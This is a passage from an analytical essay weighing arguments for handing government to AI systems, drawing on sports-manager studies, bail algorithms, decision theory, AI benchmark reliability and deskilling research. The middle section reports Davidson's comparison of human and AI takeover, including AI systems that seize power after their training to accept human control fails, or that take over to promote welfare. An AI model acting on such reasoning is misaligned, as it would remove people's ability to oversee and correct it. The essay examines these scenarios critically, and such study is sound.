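A club that keeps its manager may know something that researchers don't, for example that its best striker is about to return from injury. Ter Weel therefore also used the time left on the manager's contract to estimate the effect of sacking him. A long contract makes sacking expensive, so it affects the club's decision, but it presumably has no direct effect on results. Ter Weel found no significant improvement this way either. But in an early version of the analysis, the estimated benefit was positive and smaller than its standard error, so the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a useful effect.

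Other Dutch studies found similar results. Bruinshoofd and ter Weel (2003), in *Manager to go?*, found that teams would have recovered faster if they had kept their managers. Van Ours (2026), in *Dust in the Wind*, studied 31 replacements over seven seasons. For each one, he looked for a different season in which the same club was doing equally badly against expectations but kept its manager, using bookmakers' odds to allow for the strength of opponents. Teams gained 0.21 points per match after a replacement and 0.38 in the matched cases without one, but the difference is not statistically significant. His figures are compatible with a new manager lowering a team's results by almost half a point per match or raising them by about a tenth of a point, so a large benefit is unlikely.

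These studies are good evidence that a before-and-after comparison can make a useless change look successful, but weaker evidence about replacing governments. A new manager comes from the same pool as the old one and inherits the same players, whereas an AI government would be a different kind of ruler. Some governments also decline for lasting reasons, such as the ruling party's control of the courts, and won't recover on their own.

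Van Ours also explains why a club might sensibly sack a manager who is better than the average replacement. Suppose managers' ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a club needs 0.6 to avoid relegation, and its manager is at 0.55. A new manager would average 0.5 but have a 40% chance of reaching 0.6. The low-baseline argument can be read as a case for the same kind of gamble, which makes sense if the club knows that its manager will fail. But a club that judges him by a bad run will often underestimate him, and people who judge a government by its worst year can make the same mistake.

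### The rival is a better human government

If people could improve the present system, AI should be compared with the improved system, even if the forecast for the present one is accurate. With a baseline of 20 and the same values for success and disaster, the highest acceptable chance of disaster is 3.8%. If some reform would reliably raise human government to 45, the limit falls to 1.4%.

The reform has to be feasible, though. If it has a one in five chance of passing parliament, and failure leaves things as they are, trying it has an expected value of 25 and the limit is 3.3%. The AI system should be discounted in the same way, and it should be one that engineers can build and a legislature would accept.

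A reformed government can also use AI, so advocates of a handover need to show that AI would govern better than people advised by AI.

### What nobody sees when a judge says no

Researchers have come closest to measuring the quality of official decisions by studying bail hearings, where American judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm on past cases from New York. They estimated that it could cut crime by about a quarter without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without more crime. They found similar results in national data. Judges appeared to treat noise in the cases as useful information. The economist Mullainathan, who worked on the study, later wrote that judges are also inconsistent with one another and from day to day.

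Any comparison of an algorithm's decisions with a judge's faces what *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls the selective labels problem, in which the human decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody finds out what that defendant would have done if released. When the algorithm would have released someone the judge jailed, researchers can't tell whether the judge made a mistake or noticed something in court that was missing from the file.

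Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges. Suppose two judges receive similar cases, and the lenient one releases 90 of every 100 defendants while the strict one releases 80. Researchers know how all 90 behaved, so they can have the algorithm choose ten of them to jail and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. If the algorithm's group commits fewer crimes, the algorithm has done better than the strict judge while jailing the same number of people. But this method gives no information about defendants whom even lenient judges jail, who are often the ones people worry about most.

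Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) also used the nearly random assignment of New York bail judges to correct for the unseen outcomes of defendants who were not released. The corrected algorithms predicted misconduct more accurately and removed the measured algorithmic discrimination. An algorithm trained only on defendants whom judges released can therefore be worse than it needs to be, which makes the judges look better by comparison.

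Human performance also changes with the circumstances. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2024) studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50%. Albright suggests that the recommendation gave judges cover if a defendant later committed a violent crime. If she is right, some judges jail people out of fear of blame, and protecting judges from unfair blame might achieve part of the improvement that advocates of algorithms want. Measuring judges only under present incentives would therefore underestimate what they can do.

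Bail is also an unusually easy case, because courts make thousands of similar decisions and most of the results are known within months. When a country stays out of a war, nobody finds out how the war would have gone. History makes governments look worse than they are because nobody counts the famines that a grain reserve prevented, but it also makes them look better because the prosperity that a bad law prevented goes uncounted too. It is hard to know which error is larger, so Bartlett should not treat the dismal record of human government as beyond question.

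### The presidents' IQ scores

Bartlett's only measurements of real rulers are the IQs of 12 American presidents, from 91 for George W. Bush to 182 for Bill Clinton. He attributes them to the Lovenstein Institute, a supposed think tank in Scranton, Pennsylvania. The fact-checking site Snopes reports that neither the institute nor the people quoted in the original story exist.

According to the Museum of Hoaxes' *The Lovenstein Institute IQ Report*, the scores began as a joke on a website and spread by email in July 2001. The Guardian and the Doonesbury comic strip fell for the hoax. History News Network found that the Scranton phone company had no listing for the institute, and noted that The Guardian had published a retraction. Pranksters later built a website for the institute, which may be why it still looked genuine to Bartlett 15 years later.

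The hoax's scores are also implausible. The Unit for the Study of Personality in Politics' *George W. Bush Low Intelligence Myth Debunked* (2001) reports that John F. Kennedy scored 119 on a fairly crude test, not the 174 given in the hoax, and that Richard Nixon scored 143, not 155. PolitiFact found no public record of any president's IQ, so these corrections are uncertain, as is the claim in Bartlett's footnote that Jimmy Carter disclosed a score of 176.

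Bartlett's argument depends little on the table of rulers' IQ scores. He calls the scores very approximate and argues that even an IQ above 150 means little for a task as complex as governing, so lower scores would, if anything, help him. But the table is his only measurement of any ruler, and IQ is a poor one because it measures a leader's ability, not how well the country was governed.

### Which human and which AI

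Rulers are rarely typical people. Bartlett opens his essay with the journalist H. L. Mencken's 1920 complaint that national elections favour "the most devious and mediocre" candidate. If Mencken was right, comparing an AI with the average citizen makes human government look better than it is.

Tom Davidson, who researches the risks of advanced AI, considers a more extreme kind of selection in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He asks whether it would be worse for a person to take over the world with the help of AI or for an AI system to take over by itself, and he leans towards thinking the person would be worse.

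Davidson first compares a random person with a future AI system, and expects the AI to live up to human moral standards better. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems for being helpful and honest, and can monitor them far more closely than anyone can monitor a person. But random people don't take over the world, so the relevant comparison is between a human willing to seize power and an AI whose training to accept human control has failed. Both are probably worse than the average of their kind.

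If AI systems' values vary more than humans' do, the AI systems that seize power can have worse values than the humans who do, even if AI systems have better values on average. Suppose we score values so that humans average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and AI systems average 60 with a standard deviation of 30 because we know much less about what they will care about. If both follow a bell curve and only those below 30 seize power, the humans who do so average 26 and the AI systems average 14.

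Davidson uses a graph of this kind but explains that it is not quite right, because whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term goals than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom. An AI system could care deeply about human welfare and still take over to promote it. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that the system's training to cooperate had failed, but only moderate evidence that its other values were bad.

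So a lot depends on how closely the willingness to seize power goes with bad values. Suppose those who seize power are, on average, two standard deviations below normal in their respect for limits. If *r* is the correlation between that respect and good values, their average score is

average for their kind − 2 × *r* × standard deviation.

If the correlation is 0.8 for both, the humans average 34 and the AI systems 12. If only the AI correlation falls, to 0.3, the AI systems average 42. Davidson's conclusion depends on something like the second case. He has a reason to expect a strong correlation in humans, since the people most likely to seize power are narcissistic or ruthless, and some are sadistic or want revenge. But he points out that a ruler who is already secure and rich has less reason to mistreat anyone.

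Davidson also thinks an AI system would make fewer catastrophic blunders, though he admits that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well.

Readers objected that AI systems trained by trial and error often learn goals their trainers did not intend, and that such goals may mean nothing to us. They also thought an AI takeover was more likely than a human one to end in extinction, because even a tyrant usually wants other people around, if only to obey him, and people who survive a tyranny may eventually recover. Another reader replied that past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, so history is a poor guide to what someone without that need would do.

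Davidson himself raises the most serious difficulty. His evidence that AI systems are decent comes from models trained largely to be helpful, honest and harmless. He expects future systems to get most of their later training from automated tasks that reward getting things done, and says this could lead them to waste much of the future on things people don't value. He still expects them to create a great deal of value, but this is a guess about systems unlike the ones he has seen.

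His argument also concerns two ways of seizing power, so it does not show that people should hand power over voluntarily. An elected government that must obey courts and face voters is a much better baseline than a usurper. The public would also choose the AI system that seemed most trustworthy, and would not knowingly choose one that had just escaped human control. This creates a different selection problem. If one system in ten is dangerous and dangerous systems pass tests of trustworthiness as easily as safe ones, a system that passes still has a 10% chance of being dangerous.

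Davidson's comparison does affect the baseline if a human takeover is likely. Suppose ordinary government is worth 20, but there is a 10% chance that someone will use AI to impose a tyranny worth −500. The baseline is then −32. If success and disaster are valued as before, the limit on acceptable risk rises from 3.8% to 8.7%. An advocate could fairly use this argument, as long as there is no better way to prevent the tyranny.

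### What to measure

To find out how often bad governments recover, researchers could set a threshold for failure in advance, list every government that fell below it, and follow each one, whether or not it was replaced. This would be the political version of the football studies, although governments are harder to match than clubs.

Trials can compare AI with reform directly. A city that lends money to small businesses could randomly assign applications to four groups: officials working as they do now, officials using an improved procedure, officials with AI advice, and an AI system that decides alone. If 20% of borrowers now default, about 900 loans in each group would give the city an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%. The city should also approve a small random sample of the applications that each group wants to reject, because otherwise it won't learn which rejections were mistakes.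 Courts can't safely release a random sample of defendants who seem dangerous, so researchers will still have to rely on differences between judges.

Developers could test Davidson's argument by training many versions of a model, making some less willing to accept correction, and measuring whether those versions also treat people worse. This would estimate the correlation in models weak enough to study safely, though more capable systems might be different.

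A good result in the loan trial would be a reason to let AI handle the city's loans. It would be weak evidence about whether AI should decide whether to go to war, because a country makes few such decisions and cannot assign them at random.

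## How much worse a replacement could be, and for whom

Even a correct estimate of the baseline doesn't show how much worse a replacement could be. Terrible situations can usually get worse, though people who favour desperate measures often treat all outcomes below some line as equally bad. The people who propose a gamble are also often not the ones who would be harmed if it failed.

### When a wider spread of outcomes is an advantage

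Suppose a country needs a score of 50 to survive as an independent state, and under its present government it would score 20 on average. If the possible scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the country has about a 0.1% chance of reaching 50. A replacement with the same average but a standard deviation of 30 would have about a 16% chance. So would a replacement with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 50. People who care only about whether the country survives would therefore find the two replacements equally good, even though the second averages 20 points less.

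Greater variance helps a country that expects to fall below the threshold of 50 but hurts one that expects to clear it. If a country expects to score 60, raising its standard deviation from 10 to 30 would cut its chance of reaching 50 from 84% to 63%.

Outcomes below the line also differ in how bad they are. A conquered country may keep its language and most of its people, or it may lose both. If a score below −40 represents mass killing, the present government has about a one in a billion chance of ending there. The replacement that averages 20 has a 2.3% chance, and the one that averages zero has a 21% chance. These two replacements looked equally good when only independence counted, but the second is about nine times as likely to end in mass killing.

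By the break-even formula, a gamble with a 10% chance of success improves things on average only if the gain from success is more than nine times the loss from failure, both measured against staying put. Pure threshold reasoning treats that loss as zero, so any chance of success, however small, is enough. An advocate who reasons this way has to show that failure would leave people almost no worse off. This is true of a patient who will die tomorrow without an operation, but seldom of the subjects of a bad government, because nearly all of them still have something that a worse government could take.

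### Yudkowsky and Ladish on desperate measures

Human extinction is about the lowest possible baseline, although some people would consider permanent torment worse. In an essay known as "Death with Dignity", posted on 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that researchers would almost certainly fail to make advanced AI safe and that everyone would die as a result. He still advised against adopting schemes just because they had a slight chance of working, although threshold reasoning would seem to support doing so if he was right and people had almost nothing to lose.

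Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested that people stop aiming at survival, which he thought they would probably not achieve, and aim to die with more "dignity". He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds counts as one more unit. Raising the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million therefore counts as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, although the second change would save about 170,000 times as many lives on average. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains that people who care about an all-or-nothing goal often give up when they see no decent chance of reaching it, and that a goal that comes in degrees gives them a reason to keep working.

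It also removes an excuse for wild schemes. Yudkowsky expected people to reason that everyone would die unless some convenient assumption were true, so they might as well assume it. He objected that people who do this rarely stop at one assumption. Someone who relies on three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a one in a thousand chance of existing. He also thought such schemes usually do harm by drawing people and money away from careful work that could take advantage of unexpected good news.

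This second objection shows that people who are nearly certain to die can still lose their small chance of survival. If careful work gives humanity a 2% chance, a scheme that would ruin that work has to offer more than 2%. Its inventor may believe that it offers 10%, but the true figure could easily be below 2%, because people who choose the most promising of dozens of schemes tend to choose one whose chances they have overestimated.

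If people could tell that breaking an ordinary moral rule would raise the chance of survival by even one in 100,000, it would follow that they should still break it. But with effects so small, they may not know whether lying to the public, for example, raises that chance or lowers it. The damage to other people's trust is much easier to predict.

Jeffrey Ladish answered Yudkowsky in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He accepted the aim of maximising the log odds of survival but found the talk of dying demoralising. He borrowed an alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind and plays to limit the damage will usually lose. The better strategy is to work out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and play as though one will turn up.

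Ladish believed he and Yudkowsky were recommending the same strategy in different moods. He told people who had no real outs to look for some rather than settle for the nearest plan and try to make it work. He also said most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to succeed, so playing to one's outs does not justify them. He thought a workable plan would probably need several unlikely things to go right, and that it was reasonable to work on one of them without assuming the rest would follow.

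The card game suits threshold reasoning because a player who loses narrowly is no better off than one who loses badly. The player also knows the rules and can count the remaining cards. People judging a government or a technology know much less, and one of their chances of a good outcome may be that things are less desperate than they think. They give up that chance if they take a gamble that would ruin a country whose troubles were about to pass.

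### Choosing by the worst case

Cautious people often reverse threshold reasoning. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their position in it. He thought they should follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Maximin is a bad rule for most decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of one option worth 7 or 6 and another worth 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, and so gives up a possible gain of eight to avoid a possible loss of one. Rawls knew this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists three conditions that he set for using the rule:

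1. People have no basis, or only a very insecure one, for estimating probabilities.
2. The option that maximin picks guarantees a minimum they can live with, so they care relatively little about doing better.
3. The other options could have outcomes that they could not accept.

Rawls later said that the condition about probabilities mattered least. The economist John Harsanyi rejected maximin and thought that people who know nothing about the probabilities should treat all positions as equally likely. But if one option yields either 0 or 100 and another yields either 0.01 or 1, maximin picks the second, which makes sense if the chooser needs 0.01 to stay alive and otherwise seems absurd. The second option keeps that chooser above the minimum they need, whereas the debtor who needs 50 by tomorrow is already below theirs and has to gamble on the first.

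The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions in 2006 to defend a precautionary principle for threats such as climate change. He added the condition that the feared outcomes must be realistic, so that nobody can block a policy by imagining a disaster. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought this rule explained why buying insurance makes sense, and that disputes about climate policy were really about whether the conditions hold. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that his principle matches our intuitions and argues that a handful of precautions used in navigation match them better. Even if that is right, Rawls's conditions may still describe some choices well.

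Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The conditions for using it fit a permanent handover to AI fairly well if people already live in a decent democracy. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk, most citizens can live with what they have, and a ruler they could never remove might do things they could not accept. An advocate of AI rule could object that democracy doesn't guarantee an acceptable outcome either, since a democracy might start a nuclear war. If the worst realistic outcome of both options is extinction, maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

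A low baseline poses a more direct problem for the precautionary argument. People starving under a dictator have no minimum they can live with, so Rawls's second condition fails. Telling them to protect their current situation makes little sense if it will kill them. To this extent, the low-baseline argument answers the precautionary principle well, and its advocates are right to begin with how bad things are.

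An unacceptable baseline can still be much better than the worst replacement. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described a dying lake that might be saved by adding iron acetate, which would also do some harm to animals that drink the water. Scientists disagree about whether the chemical would save the lake, or whether the lake would recover without it or die either way. Hansson valued the lake's death at −12 and the harm to animals at −5.

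| Choice | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, we would do nothing, because adding the chemical could leave a dead lake with bad water, which is worse than a dead lake alone. Minimax regret instead leads to adding the chemical. Under this rule, we compare each choice with the best one available in the same circumstances and pick the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfall is 5 for adding the chemical and 7 for doing nothing. Hansson considered maximin the truly precautionary rule. But a dead lake is hardly an acceptable minimum, so Rawls's conditions do not support using maximin here.

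We then have to weigh the size of each outcome by its probability. Adding the chemical always does 5 units of harm to animals and does 12 units of good if it saves the lake, so it is worthwhile on average if the chance of saving the lake is above about 42%. If the harm were only 1 unit, a chance above about 8% would be enough.

The precautionary reply is still fully convincing when a third option offers an acceptable minimum, because Rawls's second condition concerns the safest option available, which need not be the status quo. If food aid would keep the dictator's subjects alive while they organised a new government, they would have good reason to refuse an irreversible gamble, even though their present situation is intolerable. Without such an option, the reply is much weaker.

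Rawls also applied maximin to a choice that people could never renegotiate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that maximin is usually irrational when people will have later chances to recover their losses. Maximin is therefore a better argument against a permanent handover than against a trial.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes people who focus on the worst case because they can't assign exact probabilities from people who give bad outcomes extra weight even when they can. Good data from trials would address the first group's concern but not the second's.

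### Average performance and the worst case in AI

Advocates of AI rule usually cite AI systems' best or average performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently these systems perform. The researchers wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They grouped them into families of four closely related prompts and tested 18 models.

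The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related prompts, their average score fell to 86%. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text.

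We should expect most of the fall to 86% from repetition. If its errors are unrelated, a model that is right 97% of the time will give four correct answers in a row about 89% of the time. Small error rates therefore matter a great deal to a government that makes millions of decisions. The exam consists of questions chosen because a failure on them would be surprising, so its scores are not error rates for ordinary work. It shows how often the best models make mistakes on easy questions, but miscounting a mug harms nobody, and the value of *L* depends on what a system has the power to do when it makes a mistake.

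Performance can also vary widely between kinds of task. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which tests visual tasks such as counting tangled loops, the best of six models solved 10.6% of the problems, while three people averaged 96.1%. Those models were the strongest available in the summer, and newer ones may do better. The same models were already excellent at programming, so someone who judged them by their code would have greatly overestimated how well they could do these visual tasks.

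Researchers call this unevenness "jagged" intelligence. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) represents tasks as points along a line. The system has the right answer at some scattered points and estimates the answers in between, so its errors tend to be largest in the middle of wide gaps. Users know roughly how good the system is overall but cannot see where the gaps are.

Gans compares the system to a bridge made of planks laid between pylons. Half of the spans are two metres long and safe, and the other half are eight metres long and sag dangerously. The average span is five metres, but people crossing the bridge walk 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span under their feet is 6.8 metres. If the pylons stand at random places, the average span under a walker's feet is twice the ordinary average. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to one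 and four metres, which makes the bridge safer, but people still walk 80% of the distance on the longer ones.

This mismatch disappears if testers choose tasks in the same proportions as users meet them. Testing a government that way would be difficult, because its most important decisions often concern situations nobody foresaw. The model also gives a reason to prefer limited delegation. People who can see the pylons can use the short spans and avoid the long ones, so they benefit from a bridge too dangerous to cross blind. A complete handover gives up that choice, because a ruler has to decide every question that comes up.

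AI agents were also involved in several severe security incidents in 2026, which nobody could have predicted from the agents' average scores.

### One system in every office

The danger grows when every office uses the same system. Suppose 1,000 welfare offices each receive a similar application, and every official has a 3% chance of wrongly refusing it. If the officials err independently, about 30 families will be wrongly refused, and almost certainly between 10 and 50. If all the offices use one AI system that has a 3% chance of misunderstanding applications of this kind, there is a 3% chance that all 1,000 families are wrongly refused and a 97% chance that none are.

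The average is 30 in both cases, but the variance and tail risk are very different. Neighbours, charities and appeal courts can help 30 families but may be unable to help 1,000 at once, so the harm can grow faster than the number of errors. But someone is more likely to notice 1,000 identical refusals than 30 scattered ones, and engineers can correct a single system everywhere at once. The shared system is therefore most dangerous where an error does its damage before anyone can correct it.

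Asking the system again may not reveal the error. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes a test of 38 models on graduate economics exam problems, repeated in five waves. When the models did not have to explain their answers, they got 55% of the ordinary problems right, but changed their answer to a given problem less than once on average over the five waves. Adding a misleading detail cut accuracy to 44% and left the answers just as stable. An official who got the same answer twice from one of these models would have learned very little about whether it was right.

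Using models from several companies would help only if they fail on different questions. The six models in *An Exam for Active Observers* did, since the sets of problems they could solve overlapped only weakly. But *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found the reverse for everyday reasoning, such as what happens to soup when someone turns on the stove. Different models made very similar errors, even on individual questions that seemed unremarkable. Human participants also tended to repeat their own mistakes. A government that relied on several models would have to check whether they made the same mistakes in each kind of work it gave them.

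### Who has little to lose

So far the baseline has been a single number for a whole country, but some people in a country live much worse than others. Suppose 10% of them are persecuted and live at −30, and the rest live at 40. The average is 33. If a successful replacement is worth 60 to everyone and a disaster −1,000, the persecuted should accept a risk of disaster of up to 8.5%, and the others up to 1.9%. At a risk of 5%, the persecuted minority would gain on average from a change that the majority should refuse. An advocate who describes only the minority's lives makes the baseline look lower than it is for most of the people who would share the risk, which is one reason Häggström insists on consent.

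The majority should not find this too comforting, because its refusal leaves the minority at −30. If the majority can help the persecuted without risking a disaster for everyone, it has a strong duty to do so.

People with the worst lives may also suffer most if the replacement fails. If an AI system stopped welfare payments for six months, recipients with savings would be annoyed, but those without might go hungry. Farmers who grow barely enough to eat may sensibly refuse a new seed with a higher average yield if its harvests vary more, because one failed harvest could kill them. The claim that poor people "have little to lose" often comes from richer people, and it wrongly assumes that people who have little can lose it without serious harm.

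People's appetite for risk is also an unreliable guide to whether a gamble is worth taking. In a 1979 study, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds (about a month's income for a typical family) for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble loses 3,200 on average, but 92% of participants preferred it. When the same sums were gains, 80% preferred the certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000.

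Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the study's choices in 2020 with about 4,000 people in 19 countries, adjusting the sums to local incomes. They found the original pattern in 94% of the questions, though the effects tended to be smaller. In both studies the choices were hypothetical, so they may not show exactly what people would do with their own money.

These results suggest that describing a baseline differently can make a gamble attractive without changing its odds. Listeners may want to gamble if a speaker compares the country with its prosperous past, because the status quo then looks like a certain loss. Comparing the country with a neighbour at war makes the same status quo look like a gain worth protecting. But Kahneman and Tversky also found that 83% of people would rather lose 5 for certain than face a one in a thousand chance of losing 5,000. A handover that would probably go well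 but carried a small risk of catastrophe is more like this last gamble, so it might frighten people more than the odds justified.

### Gambling with what other people have

Leaders sometimes have much less to lose than the people they lead. In 1994, George Downs and David Rocke used a formal model to examine leaders who are losing a war. Citizens don't know everything their leader knows, so they judge partly by results and threaten to remove a leader who fails. This threat discourages reckless wars. But a leader who expects to lose office after a defeat may keep fighting even when citizens would want peace if they had the same information. Economists and political scientists call this gambling for resurrection.

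Suppose that if the leader makes peace now, the citizens will be 20 units worse off and he will lose his job. If he fights on, there is a 10% chance of a victory that leaves the citizens 30 units better off and a 90% chance of a defeat that leaves them 60 units worse off. Continuing the war would leave them 51 units worse off on average, so they should want peace. But the leader would also lose his job after a defeat, so fighting on gives him a 10% chance of keeping it, while peace gives him none. For him this is a pure threshold problem, in which the depth of the defeat doesn't matter, and the citizens bear all of the loss.

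This result is awkward for followers of Popper, because the threat of removal that keeps most governments in check gives a failing one a reason to gamble. A government that expects to lose the next election might hand a troubled health service to an untested AI system for the same reason. Success could keep the government in office. If the system failed, ministers would lose little more than they were going to lose anyway, and patients would bear the rest of the harm. A company falling behind its competitors could have a similar reason to release a system before testing it properly. When someone argues from a low baseline, we should therefore ask whose baseline it is. If the person recommending the gamble is the one in trouble, it is better judged by someone who would share the losses but would not be rescued by success.

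Sometimes the people who recommend a desperate measure also helped to make the situation desperate. *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (Gardiner, 2010) examines a proposal to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight. Its supporters concede that cutting emissions would be far better, but countries have failed to do so. The supporters argue that people may one day have to choose between spraying and a climate catastrophe, and that spraying would be the lesser evil, so they want to start research now.

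Gardiner doubts that the argument is as decisive as it looks. Spraying would do nothing about the carbon dioxide that makes the oceans more acidic, and its effects would probably vary by region. Big research projects also create institutions with an interest in finishing them, so research might make spraying more likely even if spraying turned out to be a bad idea. He worries more deeply about who is making the argument. Rich countries produced most of the emissions and could still cut them, but much of the harm from delay falls on poor countries and people not yet born. The present generation therefore has a motive to accept weak arguments that reduce its responsibilities.

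The argument sounds better when it comes from the victims. Some people say that desperate nations would be justified in using geoengineering, and that rich nations ought to help them by paying for the research. Gardiner (2013) rejects two versions of this argument in *The Desperation Argument for Geoengineering*. He adds that asking only whether the desperate would be justified hides other important ethical questions, including why they are desperate, since rich nations that can afford the research can also afford to cut their emissions.

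Officials who neglect a public service may later cite its failures as a reason to hand it to an AI system. If they could repair the service, its condition is partly their choice, and its failures don't prove that nothing safer than the AI system would work. Patients or pupils who depend on the service may still be desperate, and may reasonably prefer the AI system to continued neglect. But their preference is a reason to help them by the safest means available, which may be the repair the officials have put off.

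## Whether power given to an AI system can be taken back

Many proposals for giving power to AI assume that people could restore the old arrangement if the new one went badly. Bartlett's gradual introduction and the case for pilot programs both depend on this assumption.

A delegation of power is legally reversible if somebody has the right to end it. It is practically reversible if people could then do the work themselves, and politically reversible if those with the right to end it could win enough support to do so. Suppose a parliament passes a law putting an AI system in charge of pensions. It can repeal the law quickly, but the ministry can't take the work back if nobody left there can calculate a pension. Parliament also won't repeal the law if millions of pensioners receive more under the new system and would vote against anyone who proposed ending it.

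### Skills and staff

The best-known evidence that people lose skills when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of their work is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. After that, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those without AI in the three months after.

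Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age, sex and reason for the examination, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they were highly skilled to begin with.

However, the study had no comparison group of centres without AI. Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors or different patients could explain part of the fall. The centres that started with the highest detection rates had the largest drops, as regression to the mean would predict. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*,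 a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors get worse at working without AI after using it.

The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, so the study does not show whether their skill would return if they stopped using it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested this in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it, and after giving it up. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards, but the last figure was barely different from the first once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. Pedersen and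 colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary.

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in detection without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the study a "reassuring signal", but three years of practice could have hidden a decline. The Norwegian figures for experienced doctors are still compatible with a fall of about five points. AI had not improved these doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much. All the doctors in these studies also kept doing colonoscopies themselves, whereas officials who hand over their decisions completely get no practice.

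An organization can recover lost skills only if it has people to relearn them. Suppose a benefits agency has 1,000 caseworkers who each decide 20 claims a week, and it keeps 100 of them after an AI system takes over. If the agency has to switch the system off, the remaining staff can decide only 2,000 of the 20,000 claims that arrive each week. If hiring and training replacements takes 26 weeks, the backlog will reach 468,000 claims. Faced with that backlog, a minister with full legal authority to end the delegation might reasonably keep a faulty system. Part of the cost of being able to go back is paying caseworkers the agency no longer needs, and that spending is an obvious target for cuts.

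Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes how choices of technology become hard to reverse even when the technology is nothing special. Organisations build their routines around it, spend money they cannot recover, and need to stay compatible with one another. In the United States, one railway gauge replaced more than twenty others largely because the Union, which used it, won the Civil War. An AI system could become just as hard to replace if courts, hospitals and tax offices all designed their records around it.

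### Why people keep what they would have rejected

Voters can also change their minds about a reform after they have lived with it. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) explains how this can happen even if everybody is rational and nobody dislikes risk. Suppose a reform will help an industry that employs 40 of 100 voters and hurt one that employs the other 60. Twenty of those 60 will be able to move to the first industry, so the reform benefits 60 people and harms 40. Each winner gains 0.2 and each loser loses 0.2.

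If the 60 voters in the second industry don't know which of them will be able to move, each has a one in three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two in three chance of losing it. Each therefore expects to lose about 0.067, so all 60 vote against the reform and it fails. But if a government imposed it anyway, 60 people across the two industries would discover they had gained and would vote to keep it. Fernandez and Rodrik point to the trade reforms of Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Business opposed these reforms when authoritarian governments imposed them, but later became the reforms' strongest defender.

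An advocate of AI rule could fairly use this result to argue that people who reject it in surveys might still be glad to have it. But in another of the paper's examples, everyone expects a small gain and the reform passes, then 70% of people turn out to lose and can repeal it. A reform that voters reject stays rejected, because nobody finds out who would have gained. In these examples, a reform survives a second vote because most people are better off with it.

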